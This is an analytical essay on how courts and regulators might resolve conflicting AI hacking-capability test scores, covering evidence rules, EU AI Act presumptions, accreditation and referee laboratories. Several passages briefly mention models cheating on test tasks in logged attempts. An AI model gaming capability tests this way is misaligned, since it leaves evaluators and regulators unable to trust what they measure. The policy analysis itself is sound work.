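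Each side would also want to examine the other's test. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) surveys all 24 proceedings in which parties contested access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyzes DNA mixtures. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. The paper argues that earlier validation studies are often a poor substitute for testing a system on the facts of the case, because a model's performance can change with its inputs. The institute in the dispute might likewise receive the laboratory's validation report but not its scaffold. Judges can seal records and issue protective orders, as the lawyers' blog Drug and Device Law (2026) points out, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

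Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 could affect evaluations that a language model has graded. It would extend Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, which might include the model's grades. According to National Law Review, hearings under the rule will probably require error rates and validation studies, and the rule could realistically be adopted in late 2027 at the earliest. *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (Williams, 2026) argues that the proposal needs revising to address reliability and transparency properly.

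### Presumptions

A judge would probably admit both scores and then have to choose between them. A presumption affects that choice by changing what each side has to show. Suppose the law presumed the institute's 55% correct, and the government sued the developer for ignoring the duty. Under Rule 301, the default in federal civil cases, the developer would only have to produce some contrary evidence, such as its laboratory's 46%. The government would still have to prove its case, and would lose if the judge found the two tests equally convincing. A statute could instead require the developer to prove the institute wrong, in which case the government would win a tie.

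A presumption in favour of the accredited laboratory would have less effect in this lawsuit, because the government already has the burden of proof. It would mainly spare the developer from defending the laboratory's methods until someone challenged them.

In EU product law, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the Commission's request) gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Accreditation serves a different purpose, which is to show that a testing or certification body is competent. Regulation 765/2008 treats accreditation as the preferred way to show this, and requires any member state that offers it to name a single national accreditation body. Under the AI Act, assessment bodies that meet the relevant harmonised standards are also presumed fit to certify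 high-risk AI systems, to the extent that the standards cover the Act's requirements.

None of this would make the laboratory's 46% presumptively correct. For the most capable general-purpose models, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* presumes that developers who comply with harmonised standards have met the obligations those standards cover. Until such a standard exists, developers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following the code doesn't give them this presumption. If the EU adopted a standard for hacking tests, authorities would presume that a developer who followed it had tested its model properly, but they wouldn't have to presume that the score was right.

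The AI Act presumes some capabilities from the computing power used to train a model. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk class, if developers used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each training token), a model with 100 billion parameters would pass that point after about 17 trillion tokens. Two bodies could agree on the number of operations far more easily than on a hacking score, because they would calculate it from the same training records, although computing power only predicts what a model can do.

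A developer can try to use tests to rebut its model's classification as a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk, and the Commission rejects the argument if the developer hasn't substantiated it well enough. A score of 46% on one hacking test would help only a little. Accreditation would give the Commission more reason to trust the records behind the score, but it wouldn't show that the model would also have failed with a better scaffold.

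The Act also provides for benchmarks, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for ones that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a varied set of benchmarks through principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. An error on one test would then matter less, but a laboratory that allowed the model too few tokens on every test could still misclassify it.

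Connecticut's pilot also gives an assessor's work a limited role in court. Fathom, a group that supported the law, calls this "evidentiary support", which overstates it. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can use evidence of verification only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that a model caused, and only if the harm falls within the scope the state approved. In enforcement actions by the Attorney General or a state agency, the evidence is inadmissible and creates no "presumption, inference or defense". The Act doesn't create a presumption in private lawsuits either, so a jury can decide how much weight to give the verification.

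Developers lose even this if they acted recklessly, misled the assessor or failed to make a required correction. Under the Act's wording, the whole provision does not apply to such developers, which taken literally would also lift the ban on using verification in enforcement actions. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) more sensibly interprets the wording as making the evidence inadmissible for those developers.

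Under the Act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, metrics and target levels, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. One approved organisation could therefore accept a success rate of up to 60% on a hacking test while another accepted only 40%. Anyone comparing the two would first have to apply the same limit to both. Fathom and Kalkar et al. describe the pilot differently, as checking AI systems against standards set by the state.

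### Official determinations

The European Commission can test a model itself and act on the result. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to general-purpose models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A Commission spokesperson said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

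The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check a developer's compliance when its documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered external evaluation, among other subjects. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

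The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, shortly before the enforcement powers took effect, sets detailed rules for Article 92 evaluations. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access the developer's employees have. That is more than OpenAI agreed to give Transluce. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, but it must consider their ownership ties, their earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically exclude an expert, which is sensible because many of the best testers have worked with developers.

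The rules for choosing experts don't require accreditation or good results in interlaboratory comparisons. According to the European Commission's invitation, the AI Office's July workshop on scoring external evaluators didn't cover the Commission's own experts. The Commission could therefore appoint someone with excellent credentials whose scores nobody had compared with another body's.

A developer that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. That is long enough to run a test like AISI's standard evaluations, which took one to two weeks, but leaves little time for a thorough one. The developer receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential parts redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see much more of the file without redactions, but not the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel. It is unclear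 whether test logs would count as internal documents.

The logs matter because the developer may have no record of its own of how the Commission reached 55%. The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, and has good reason to, since a developer that watched the test could learn the tasks. The developer would then depend on the Commission to put the logs in the file.

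The Commission can also act before any of this happens. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a *prima facie* finding, one that looks well founded at first sight. An early score of 55% might contribute to such a finding even if a later test contradicted it. A developer that disputes its model's placement in the systemic-risk class can ask for reassessment only after six months, and must offer new reasons. Moonshot AI replaced Kimi K3 in about three months, so a decision could easily still be in force after the model has been replaced.

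The AI Office's role has also grown. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments make it the only supervisor of AI systems built on the same company's general-purpose model, and responsible for their conformity assessments, with some exceptions. The Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Because the Office tests, supervises and penalises the same companies, it has good reason to seek an outside check on its testing, which accreditation could provide.

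Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, but judges don't repeat complex technical assessments. Since *Tetra Laval*, a merger case decided in 2005, they have asked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the Commission's conclusion. They have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

American judges are also cautious about overruling technical findings. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's finding as arbitrary if, for instance, the agency ignored an important part of the problem. In *Baltimore Gas*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. Since the Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, however, judges no longer defer in the same way to an agency's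 reading of a statute.

In the dispute, an American court might therefore accept 55% as a reasonable measurement and still decide for itself whether the statute refers to success with 16 million tokens or with 50 million. Accreditation would help the developer most on the measurement. An agency would look more arbitrary if it gave no reason for dismissing a validated, fully logged test from an accredited laboratory than if it dismissed an undocumented score.

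### Recognition in other countries

If the developer's laboratory is in Korea and the developer wants to use its report in Britain, mutual recognition may spare the laboratory a second assessment by the British accreditation body. But British regulators aren't parties to that arrangement, so a regulator could ask for a new test, or accept the 46% result and apply a threshold of 40%.

A law can create the missing obligation to accept accredited bodies' results. Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities in the EU to recognise accreditation bodies from other member states if those bodies have passed peer evaluation, and to accept certificates and reports from the organisations they accredit. This obligation falls on national authorities, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models.

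Governments can also agree by treaty to recognise each other's tests. Under the 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States, each side accepts assessments by the other's designated bodies, but only in listed sectors such as telecommunications equipment. An American laboratory that tests a radio for sale in Germany has to apply European requirements. Under a similar agreement for AI, a Korean laboratory testing a model for Britain would have to use Britain's threshold and token budget, so Britain would first have to specify both.

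Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding shouldn't transfer automatically to another jurisdiction or another use, because a system's risks depend on its setting. This argument is stronger for risk than for capability, since the same checkpoint with the same scaffold and budget should be as good at hacking in London as in Seoul. However, the regulator would need proof that it was the same checkpoint, because developers can release different versions in different places. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to discuss which versions of the models involved in the summer's incidents were available in the EU.

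A regulator could therefore accept a foreign laboratory's logs and score but apply its own rule for reaching a verdict. It should be more careful about accepting foreign verdicts. Connecticut's Act requires a study of reciprocity with other states, due with an evaluation of the pilot by the end of 2028. If states accepted one another's verifications without further checks, a developer could use the most lenient organisation in any of them.

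### Four ways to settle the dispute

The legislature could decide in advance what happens when competent bodies disagree. The table applies four possible rules to the scores of 46% and 55%.

| Rule | Result | Who gains | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official result prevails | The duty applies | The institute, and whoever directs it | The institute's method, reasons and logs |
| A referee laboratory decides | Close to even odds | Neither side in advance | The preserved checkpoint, tasks and scaffolds |
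| Results are pooled | The duty applies, by half a point | Whoever can add more results | A register of every test, and proof that all measured the same thing |
| The highest properly documented result counts | The duty applies | The public, and evaluators who are good at elicitation | Logs free of cheating, and a repeat on new tasks |

Letting the official result prevail is quick and stops developers from seeking out a favourable tester, but it doesn't always lead to the more cautious outcome. If the scores had been reversed, the developer would have escaped the duty on the institute's 46%, although another body had reported 55%. As the scores stand, the developer could win only by showing that the institute had made a mistake, and it would need the logs to do that. Accreditation for this particular test would make the institute less likely to carry it out incorrectly, but its method could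 still be wrong.

Under British food law, an inspector normally divides a sample into three parts, one for the official analyst, one for the trader, and one for the Government Chemist, who tests it as a referee if the analyst and the trader disagree. For an AI model, a preserved checkpoint and an archive of the test tasks could serve as the third part.

A referee would do better to look for the cause of the disagreement than to run one more test of its own. For example, it could run the test with both token budgets. If it got about 46% with the smaller budget and 55% with the larger one, both bodies measured correctly and the court would have to decide which budget the law requires. A single new test would end the dispute without showing who was right. Suppose competent bodies' scores follow a normal distribution centred on the midpoint of the two results, 50.5%, with the standard deviation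 that these results imply, 6.4 points. The referee would then have about a 53% chance of reporting more than 50%. Accreditation would be especially useful for the referee, because both sides would have to trust a laboratory that neither had chosen.

Pooling is easy to manipulate, although it looks fair. The average of 46% and 55% is 50.5%. If the developer commissioned another laboratory that also reported 46%, the average would fall to 49% and the duty would no longer apply. If the results were weighted by their stated uncertainty, the first laboratory could lower the average to 48.8% by claiming ± 2 instead of ± 3.

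The pooled result would also be very uncertain. Combining the stated uncertainties gives 50.5 ± 2.1%, but this assumes the two bodies' results differ only by chance. An estimate based on the gap between the results gives a 95% interval from below 0% to above 100%, because it rests on only two results. If the bodies used different budgets, the average wouldn't describe the model's success rate at either budget.

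The highest result counts because a success on a capability test proves more than a failure. This rule also rewards thorough elicitation. But suppose competent bodies' scores for a model average 45%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If five bodies tested it, there would be about an even chance that at least one would report 50% or more. That score might reflect luck or undetected cheating instead of skill, so the body that reported it should have to repeat the result on new tasks. The developer could contest the score by identifying attempts in the logs where the model cheated.

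The highest result, checked by a referee, is probably the best choice for a duty meant to guard against determined attackers. A referee alone, following a fixed procedure, would be better for a duty concerned with ordinary use. Under any of these rules, the legislature could prevent much of the disagreement by specifying the token budget and what counts as a success. It should also specify whether the duty applies during the dispute. Temporary security measures cost the developer money, but without them the model could do harm before the referee reports.

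### Whether accredited findings should have legal force

Supporters of giving accredited findings legal force can point out that courts and regulators will have to choose between conflicting results anyway. Few judges can tell a good scaffold from a bad one, but an accreditation body's assessors will at least have examined the laboratory's staff, equipment and records. Accreditation also makes findings easier to contest, because it requires laboratories to keep records. Developers, too, could plan a release around a result that regulators had to take seriously.

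Critics can reply that none of this establishes whether the method works. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in the New York court system's official documents on AI tools for legal work, which repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that don't exist. The institutions rely instead on training requirements, checklists and approval procedures, which the paper calls a category error. Legislators could make the same error if they give legal force to accredited hacking tests before anyone has measured how often those tests are wrong. The accredited DNA laboratories that wrongly included an uninvolved suspect show how serious the consequences could be.

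Supporters of a legal presumption in favour of accredited findings reasonably reply that every new field starts without error rates. A law could require accredited laboratories to take part in comparisons, which would help produce error rates. The presumption can also be weak enough for good contrary evidence to defeat it. If accredited findings had no special status, a court might have to rely on a consultancy's report with no logs.

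But being able to rebut a presumption helps only people who can gather the evidence to do it. Suppose a hospital sues a developer after criminals use its model to break into the hospital's network, and the law presumes that an accredited laboratory was right to find the model incapable of this. To rebut the finding, the hospital would probably need the checkpoint, a capable testing body and enough money for long test runs. The TrueAllele cases suggest that courts often won't order the access it would need. A government institute could perhaps overcome the presumption, but most private parties couldn't.

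For now, this is a convincing reason against a general presumption that accredited capability findings are correct. A narrower presumption would be easier to defend. Courts could presume that an accredited laboratory's records are genuine and complete, because assessors do check how a laboratory keeps them. They could extend the presumption to the score once the laboratory's results on that kind of task had held up in blind comparisons, and withdraw it if the developer refused to let the other side test the checkpoint. In the dispute, the institute would then accept that the laboratory had honestly recorded 46%, and both sides could argue directly about the token budget.
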